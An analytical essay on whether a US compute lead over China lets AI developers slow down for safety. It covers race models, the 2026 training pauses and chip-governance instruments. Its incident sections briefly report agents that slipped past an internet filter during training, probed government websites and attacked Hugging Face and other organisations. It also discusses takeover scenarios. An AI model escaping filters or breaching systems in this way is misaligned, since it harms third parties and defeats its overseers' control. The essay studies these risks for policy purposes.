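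An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), expresses Amodei's argument more directly. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e*, called *enmity*, measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

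Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will let the leader win as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without losing the race. With *e* at 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the safety the leader can choose from 0.3 to 0.6.

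But Δ is the leader's distance from the second team, and an American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American laboratory. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 0.5 for both. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.2, while the Chinese rival alone would allow 0.8. Denying chips to the Chinese developer raises the 0.8 limit but leaves the leader's safety at 0.2.

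A supporter of the controls can reply that Chinese developers mind losing to an American company more than another American company does. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their reasoning applies to each rival separately. If enmity is 0.2 for the domestic rival and 1 for the Chinese one, the limits they place on the leader's safety become 0.5 and 0.4, so the Chinese developer sets the tighter limit. Widening the gap with China from 0.4 to 0.5 then raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.5. Widening it further has no effect, because the domestic rival then sets the tighter limit.

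Controls could also force some teams out of the race. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), so going from five teams to three lowers it from 83 to 75 per cent. The risk also depends on what teams know about capabilities. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if they know each other's capabilities and 50 per cent if neither knows any capabilities, including its own, because teams that learn they are close cut their safety sharply. A leader has to know it is ahead before it can use its lead to be safer, but the same knowledge makes a close race more dangerous.

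In this model, the second team never gambles when it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, drops that restriction. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. A state that is behind may do best by waiting until it catches up. But if it badly wants to avoid losing and its current technology has a fair chance of winning, it may deploy at once despite the danger. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the other side causes a disaster.

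Stafford and colleagues prove that, for a range of conditions, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by how likely the trailing state is to win with its current technology. When this product is high, a race with one side behind is riskier than a level race. In a middle range, the reverse is true. The overall risk is often lowest when the trailing state is so far behind that even cutting corners gives it little chance of winning. A modest gap can therefore be more dangerous than no gap, and a huge gap safer than either. Jensen and colleagues' model gives a similar result through a different mechanism.

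Some behavioural evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a game risk far less than a company or a government does, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

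Chinese developers today look more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one, because they trail by months, release strong models and have their own chip industry behind them. Chip controls that leave them in that position may encourage the corner-cutting that a larger gap would discourage. Much tighter controls might set them back so far that they give up, but this is hard to achieve because even a very large compute deficit causes only a modest delay.

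A large gap could also help to end a race by agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the leader has a reason to offer this only if the trailing state is not too close behind. Aschenbrenner envisions a similar bargain with China once the United States is clearly going to win. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead also gives a country time to respond if its rival resumes development, because the rival must first close the gap.

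### When the closest rival is another leader

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei treats competition among Western companies as a separate problem that is easier to solve, because one law can bind them all. His argument therefore relies on export controls to create the lead over China, and on a law, or at least the threat of one, to make the American companies use that lead for safety. Without the law or the threat, each company still has to worry about the others.

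Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong that worry might be. The model covers the same period of accelerating AI research as Gan's work on compute shortages. Each of three laboratories decides what share of its compute to put into capability research, with the share for safety research fixed at 5 per cent. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before systems become dangerous. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory that arrives first is the most likely to win a commercial prize.

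Gan compares the laboratories by the reduction in risk they demand before they accept one more month of delay. The measure is *cumulative hazard*, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If a common rule sets one pace for everybody, a month's delay is worthwhile when it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the monthly discount rate *r*. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of

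*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning it. In Gan's baseline, *N* is 3, *π* is 0.5 and *κ* is 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule. The 0.75 contains *r* three times over because each laboratory takes account of only a third of the hazard. The 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

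| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
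| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would use 50 per cent of their compute for research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent instead, the common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller absolute reduction. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race.

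The model also shows that any argument for delay has to assume that safety research makes later systems safer. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If the research had no effect, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. In the baseline, six extra weeks of delay by all three laboratories would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. A leader with a six-month lead would gain six weeks for safety research by using a quarter of that lead.

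The rivals in this model are the leading laboratories, which can all buy American chips, so export controls don't put any of them behind the others. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, but we can still use the contest formula to work out the effect of delaying one. Let *q* be a laboratory's chance of winning. Because Gan sets the prize at three times the value each laboratory keeps even if it loses, arriving one month earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning enough to raise its expected payoff by a fraction *κ* × 3*q*(1 − *q*)/(3*q* + 1). The next table applies this formula to a developer that starts level with the leaders and then falls a year behind.

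| Competitors | Trailing developer level | Trailing developer 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| One leader and one trailing developer | 2.25% | 1.48% |
| Two level leaders and one trailing developer | 2.50% | 2.43% |

When one developer leads by a year, the reward for speed falls by about a third, which supports Amodei and Aschenbrenner. But it falls by less than 3 per cent when two developers are tied for the lead, a year ahead of the third. On these assumptions, the argument that a lead allows more spending on safety would be far stronger for a single national project than for several competing companies.

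Forcing a competitor out altogether does more in Gan's model, where the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories and 75 per cent with three. Much of that difference arises because Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed, so each laboratory takes account of half of it when there are two and a third when there are three. If each laboratory's own hazard is held fixed instead, removing one of three lowers the required reduction only from 8.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

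A careful leader can't solve the problem alone either. If one of Gan's three laboratories adopts the pace that the common rule would set, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, gives a less pessimistic account of what rivals can do without a law. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves, and a disaster would hit both. As Gan summarises the results, the firms can race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, and leading developers do keep some of their strongest models private.

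In Gan's model, devoting more compute to safety doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every laboratory has to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5 per cent, each responds by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves no compute to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1 per cent. Gan applies this comparison to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop their systems.

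## Have the leaders used their lead to slow down?

In 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped or delayed some of their training for weeks at a time. This is the first real evidence on whether a developer with a secure lead will use part of it for safety. The evidence supports chip controls only if the companies slowed down because they were ahead of China, and they may have had other reasons.

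### Time at the top is not a lead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. By Epoch's count, first place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top lasted about seven weeks.

A company can hold first place only briefly and still be far ahead of some competitors. Suppose two American companies, A and B, take turns releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks, and a Chinese developer matches each model 30 weeks after its release. Neither company stays first for more than seven weeks, but the Chinese developer is always 30 weeks behind. It is also possible to stay first for a long time with a short lead. If A releases a better model every six weeks and B matches each one after eight, A never loses first place, yet its lead over B is only eight weeks. Epoch's figure also depends on release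 dates, since a company can drop to second place while it has a stronger unreleased model.

In the first example, A and B still overtake each other every seven weeks and compete for the same customers, investors and researchers even if the Chinese developer loses all its chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees the danger in this kind of commercial race among a handful of lightly regulated companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them. If so, the race would be mostly between two American firms.

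### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules on the safeguards that more dangerous models require. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

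This is good evidence that a lead matters to at least one developer, because Anthropic wrote the connection into its own rules. But if American rivals count as competitors, Anthropic will seldom meet the condition, since first place changes hands every seven weeks and export controls can't change that.

A company can also rewrite such a policy whenever it wants. Amodei defends this flexibility in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that when Anthropic committed to a fixed list of safety requirements, items that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the work, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. That is a fair reason to revise the details of a safety test, but a weaker reason to make the pause itself depend on the competition, since a company's model doesn't become safer when a rival has one too.

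### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses followed security failures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's first pause, in August. It affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Anthropic announced measures at the end of that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's second pause came in September. Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

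| Announcement | What the company stopped | Length | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside hacking tests and reinforcement learning in higher-risk settings | Several weeks | Breaches of three organisations during tests, disclosed in July |
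| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | Agents that got past internet limits |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; security and alignment work |

A lead over China isn't needed to explain the first three pauses. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop, even if it is behind. These pauses were also partial. For example, reinforcement learning for release is only one stage in building a model.

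Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident forced it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of a new model's *pretraining* from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it will wait longer if necessary. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, and is transferring more than 100 others.

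Smaller research projects continue, so the next model will probably arrive less than six weeks late. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei himself acknowledged this research will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less because the company had more customers than it could serve earlier in the year, and it could use chips meant for pretraining to serve them.

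Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of his essay, says he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a 12-month one. This is close to the trade-off Amodei described to ChinaTalk in 2025, when he imagined using six months of a two-year lead. But he mentions the lead to show how much of it the delay uses up, and his stated reasons for the delay are security and alignment. The nearer rivals are American, and six weeks is half the lead over a company three months behind.

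Not all of Anthropic's rivals stopped when it did. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This may matter because, in Gan's model of the race, a single careful laboratory reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The aim is to keep humans involved in *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. A company that trains three such models a year would wait a total of six weeks under a 14-day rule and about nine months under a 90-day rule. Progress would slow by less than that,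 because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

### What Amodei wants from a slowdown

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Neither reason concerns the size of the American lead.

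His plan has three steps. First, companies would give *embedded evaluators*, who are outside experts, almost the same access as employees so that they can check the companies' safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. "Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of an open letter by employees of AI companies, which Amodei links to where he introduces the phrase.

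In the essay's argument, the lead's role is to keep China from overtaking democratic countries if they slow down. The essay doesn't rely on the lead alone to produce caution. Its second step requires competing companies to move together, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei admits the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

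Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, act against smuggling, prevent unauthorised distillation and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. In the earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credited export controls with a major part in the American lead.

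Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if the lead is six to 12 months and Chinese developers carry on at their present speed, a one-year delay would use up the whole lead, and a two-year delay would put them 12 to 18 months ahead. A slowdown of that length therefore requires a much larger lead, an agreement with China, or some reason to think that Chinese developers would slow down too.

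### Would China slow down as well?

Chinese AI developers learn from American ones, so they have less to copy when the American ones slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They distill American models, use proven methods and buy similar training data. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US like this.

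How much of their lead American developers would keep depends on what they slow down. ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate research, would erase a good part of the US lead but not all. If companies instead waited longer to release finished models, the gap would probably stay about the same and might even grow, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to learn from.

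The second kind of delay, longer testing before release, is useful, especially against misuse, but it does less to reduce the risk from misalignment. ChinaTalk points out that it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities at all, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related point. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China can produce alone and those that it gets from the United States, and argue that plans for a slowdown should start from the gap that would exist during the slowdown. They pay most attention to distillation, because it may contribute a lot and seems easier to stop than the other channels. If they are right, protecting American models better would create some room for caution.

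### The price of safety rules

Many proposed safety rules would take up almost none of the lead. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

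Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run tests of this kind, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he guesses it will cost to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to perhaps 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. After both costs, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

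Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, giving up 2 per cent of the compute would shorten the lead by about three to six days. Stopping completely for six weeks would shorten it as much as reducing the compute advantage from tenfold to between 7.7 and 8.8 times.

Decisions about chips have far larger effects. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two to one. So someone worried about losing the race has much more reason to worry about chip sales than about SB 53.

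Alexander's estimate is rough, but even if it is off by a factor of five, the rules slow a company's AI development by only a few weeks. That is too little to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. Alexander accepts that if rules were one day strong enough to slow American AI substantially, the Chinese threat might become a relevant objection.

### The race as an argument against rules

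If American companies and politicians treated a lead as room for caution, we would expect them to have become more willing to accept such light rules when the lead was comfortable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes something closer to the opposite. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that American restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group with funding from Meta invoked the race in advertisements, and its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would help China.

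OpenAI did the same in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China, which the company used to argue for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules on training data. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who talk about a race sincerely fear China. It also discloses that its main funder helped pay for organisations that shaped the Biden-era chip controls, so its criticism of the race story doesn't simply support its funder's position.

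These examples count against the political half of Amodei's argument, that a large lead would answer the objection that China would jump ahead. Companies and their allies raised this objection in 2018, 2024 and 2025, although the gap between Chinese models and the frontier was very different each time. Whether they raise it seems to depend more on whether somebody has proposed a rule than on how large the lead is.

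President Trump has used the lead as a reason to keep going. Kumari reports that he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that it was important to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Even Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the country's main task as not squandering its advantage. A politician who thinks this way won't give up any of a lead to slow down, however large it becomes.

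The White House Accord on Super Intelligence reflects that position, since its controls are voluntary and it doesn't mention speed. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and other outlets report that it also provides for a committee of each company's board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the accord for recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised such evaluators, but they haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

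However, the heads of two leading companies say they are willing to accept limits. According to thezvi, Amodei now answers the objection about China by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in September that the industry should pace frontier development. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may become.

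### Danger or lead?

The timing of the pauses suggests that the companies slowed down more because of danger than because of their lead. The longer pauses came in 2026, after the gap with China had shrunk and the companies' own agents had begun to break into other people's systems. If a lead directly made companies cautious, they should have come earlier, when the gap was still 12 to 14 months by Asia Society's estimate.

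This doesn't refute the argument, because the systems changed too. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. A developer with a comfortable lead might have had no good use for it then. Perhaps Anthropic would have started pretraining in November as planned if a Chinese laboratory had been level with it. No leading developer has yet faced a Chinese laboratory that close, so nobody can tell whether the lead over China made the six-week delay possible.

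The record therefore weakens the claim that a lead alone makes a company more cautious. It can't yet be used to test the more modest claim that a lead makes caution easier for a company that already has another reason to slow down.

The export rule of November 2026 may test whether a longer lead makes American companies slow down. One source told VOA that the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship, which is already late, until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of rented chips to hurt the large pretraining runs behind such models. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027 while the American companies remain as close to one another as before, supporters of the controls should expect longer delays at those companies, including delays not forced by accidents. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to begin pretraining will be an early case,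 though the company says the decision will depend on progress in security and alignment.

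## Could control of chip supply limit the leading developers too?

The leading developers have so far slowed down only briefly and by choice. Governments could force them to slow down, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same kind of chip supply chain as Chinese developers. Export licences put conditions on chip sales, and today those conditions mostly concern where the buyer or its parent company is based. A similar licence could instead limit the size of the buyer's training runs, and nothing in the hardware would prevent governments from applying it to a data centre in Texas.

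A limit on chip sales would restrain the leading developers only slowly, because they already have huge numbers of chips and can keep running them. A limit on what they may do with those chips could take effect at once.

### Five instruments

| Instrument | Who would operate it | What it would limit | Does it affect installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip production or sales | Governments of countries with chip designers and factories | New compute, for everyone or for named buyers | No |
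| Licence for large clusters | A national regulator | How many chips one owner may gather | Only if existing owners need a licence too |
| Ceiling on training compute | A regulator or treaty body | Operations used in one training run | Yes |
| Chips that report their location or enforce limits | Chipmakers, with a regulator checking | Where chips go or what they run | Only if owners retrofit them |
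| Monitored data centres | Inspectors or outside auditors | Nothing directly, but they reveal breaches of other limits | Yes |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes what amounts to a cluster licence, under which companies could gather large numbers of the latest chips only if they joined a regulatory scheme. At first they would have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might have to wait for approval. Similarly, only countries with a certified regulatory system could import the best chips. Access would then depend on conduct, so an American laboratory could also be denied chips.

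Belfield thinks such a scheme is manageable because it has to cover only the five to ten largest companies. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than that for nuclear technology. Each item on the international control list for nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

Chips could help with enforcement. Belfield suggests registering each advanced chip under a unique identity, then randomly auditing who holds it, and later adding features such as location tracking. In one proposal, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing.

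Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that such remote checks are enough, because the technology is at an early stage and someone hiding chips could refuse to update the chips' software. On-chip features can therefore support a registry and inspections but not yet replace them.

### Thresholds that deny nobody a chip

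Existing laws single out the largest training runs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers that cross these thresholds take on duties such as publishing a safety policy or reporting serious incidents, but they don't lose access to any chips, and none of the three laws sets a maximum size for a training run. Belfield describes compute thresholds as triggers for extra scrutiny, chosen because regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it.

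A stricter duty can still leave regulators without the power to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluator, CAISI, could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a threshold would become a ceiling only if legislators gave a regulator that power.

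### What happens when new chips stop arriving?

A laboratory's chips are a *stock*, and the deliveries that add to them are a *flow*. Suppose a laboratory's compute would double every six months, as in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, but deliveries stop completely. A year later, the laboratory still has its original compute, which is a quarter of what it would have had if deliveries had continued.

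After *m* months without deliveries, the laboratory has 2<sup>−*m*/6</sup> of the compute it would have had. If the pace of research at a given level of capability again follows the square root of compute, the laboratory works at 2<sup>−*m*/12</sup> of the pace it would have had. After a year, it has a quarter of the compute and works at half the pace.

Research is no slower than on the day deliveries stopped. It may even speed up, because better models help with research and the laboratory can take compute away from customers. In Gan's baseline, customers use 45 per cent of compute and capability research uses 50 per cent. If the laboratory moved the customers' share to capability research, the pace would rise by a factor of √(95/50), or 1.38. After a year without new chips, it would be working at 69 per cent of the unrestricted pace instead of 50 per cent.

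By Gan's equations, cutting off chip supply delays a leading developer much more if it happens early. A complete stop in deliveries at the start of the 18-month period of accelerating AI research would lengthen that period to about 32 months. A stop nine months later would add less than three months, because the laboratory would already have nearly three times as much compute as at the start. Since a company such as Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, a ban that exempted existing contracts could easily come too late to cause much delay.

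A cap on chip production might also fail to limit the leaders if it doesn't limit each buyer. As in the present shortage, they could outbid smaller buyers or rent the computers those buyers already have. Their compute would then keep growing even though the total did not.

### Rationing the compute that companies already have

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, focuses on how companies use their compute. It mentions the supply of compute only in a list of alternative targets, which gives the Defense Production Act as a possible tool. That law lets the president direct private industry.

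The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is to temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

One such rule would require each company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. This would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which in early 2026 spent about a third of its compute budget on serving customers and probably about 4 per cent on safety research.

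Companies could cheat in several ways. They could label capability research as safety work, so the AI Futures Project wants them to publish the results of safety research and most of its code. Competitors could then use any capability discoveries hidden there. A company could also have an outside firm generate training data on compute that is counted as serving customers, then buy the data. The proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how each company uses its chips, and whistleblowers would provide another check.

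Quotas take effect immediately. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent for safety would also advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent for capability research, bringing the effective share for capability research to 10 per cent, a fifth of Gan's baseline. The table uses Gan's equations to compare the quotas with a stop in deliveries, both starting at the beginning of the 18-month period. It gives pace as a percentage of the unrestricted pace at the same date and level of capability.

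| Rule | Pace on the first day | Pace after a year | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 18 months |
| No new chips | 100% | 50% | 32 months |
| Quotas | 45% | 45% | 28 months |
| Quotas and no new chips | 45% | 22% | 71 months |

Combining the two rules has a much larger effect than either rule alone, because growing compute gradually makes up for a small research share. The number of months depends on the square-root assumption and on Gan's scenario, so it is less reliable than the ranking.

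Another proposal would let companies use an AI for automated research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Amodei wants the law to require a much shorter delay, of 60 to 90 days. A minimum age would slow development most when AI was speeding up its own improvement, and it would postpone when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk, if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to stay below a set level. In an example with three companies, the risk averages about 1 per cent per company per month, and the total is around 40 per cent instead of 75. At that monthly rate, the total reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. If the rule stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly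 risk would add up to 60 per cent, and the average would have to fall below 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 40. A ceiling on monthly risk therefore needs to account for how long it will apply.

The AI Futures Project likes this rule partly because it would delay the last and most dangerous stages, when AI can also contribute most to safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that the delay is a disadvantage if a trailing foreign developer keeps racing, because it can catch up just when systems are most dangerous. In the paper's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race. A risk ceiling on the leading country alone raises it to 97 per cent, and an age limit on research models to 87 per cent. Giving capability research 5 per cent of compute and safety research 25 per cent lowers it to 41 per cent.

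These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both countries finish, even the 5 per cent rule leaves the risk at 86 per cent, compared with 99 per cent in a race. So the best way to restrain American developers depends on what China does, and the case for delaying the final stages is much stronger if both countries follow the same rule.

### A ceiling below today's models

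Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement treats all developers alike and sets four main limits.

- No new training run may exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10<sup>23</sup>.
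- A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The highest limit is lower than the training compute of some models already released. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the limit to train. Existing models could stay in use, since the aim is to prevent new capabilities.

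The draft controls installed chips because their number determines how quickly a developer can reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the cluster of 200,000 H100s in the earlier example would take about three and a half hours, while 16 H100s would need five years. But those 16 chips could pass 10<sup>22</sup> in 18 days, so the limit on clusters does little to enforce the rule that developers must report runs of that size, and inspectors would need other evidence to detect them.

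Existing chips would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues argue that finding them would matter even if new chips soon outnumbered them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world's compute doubled every six months, today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total in two years, but a hidden cluster of them could still train as large a model as it can now.

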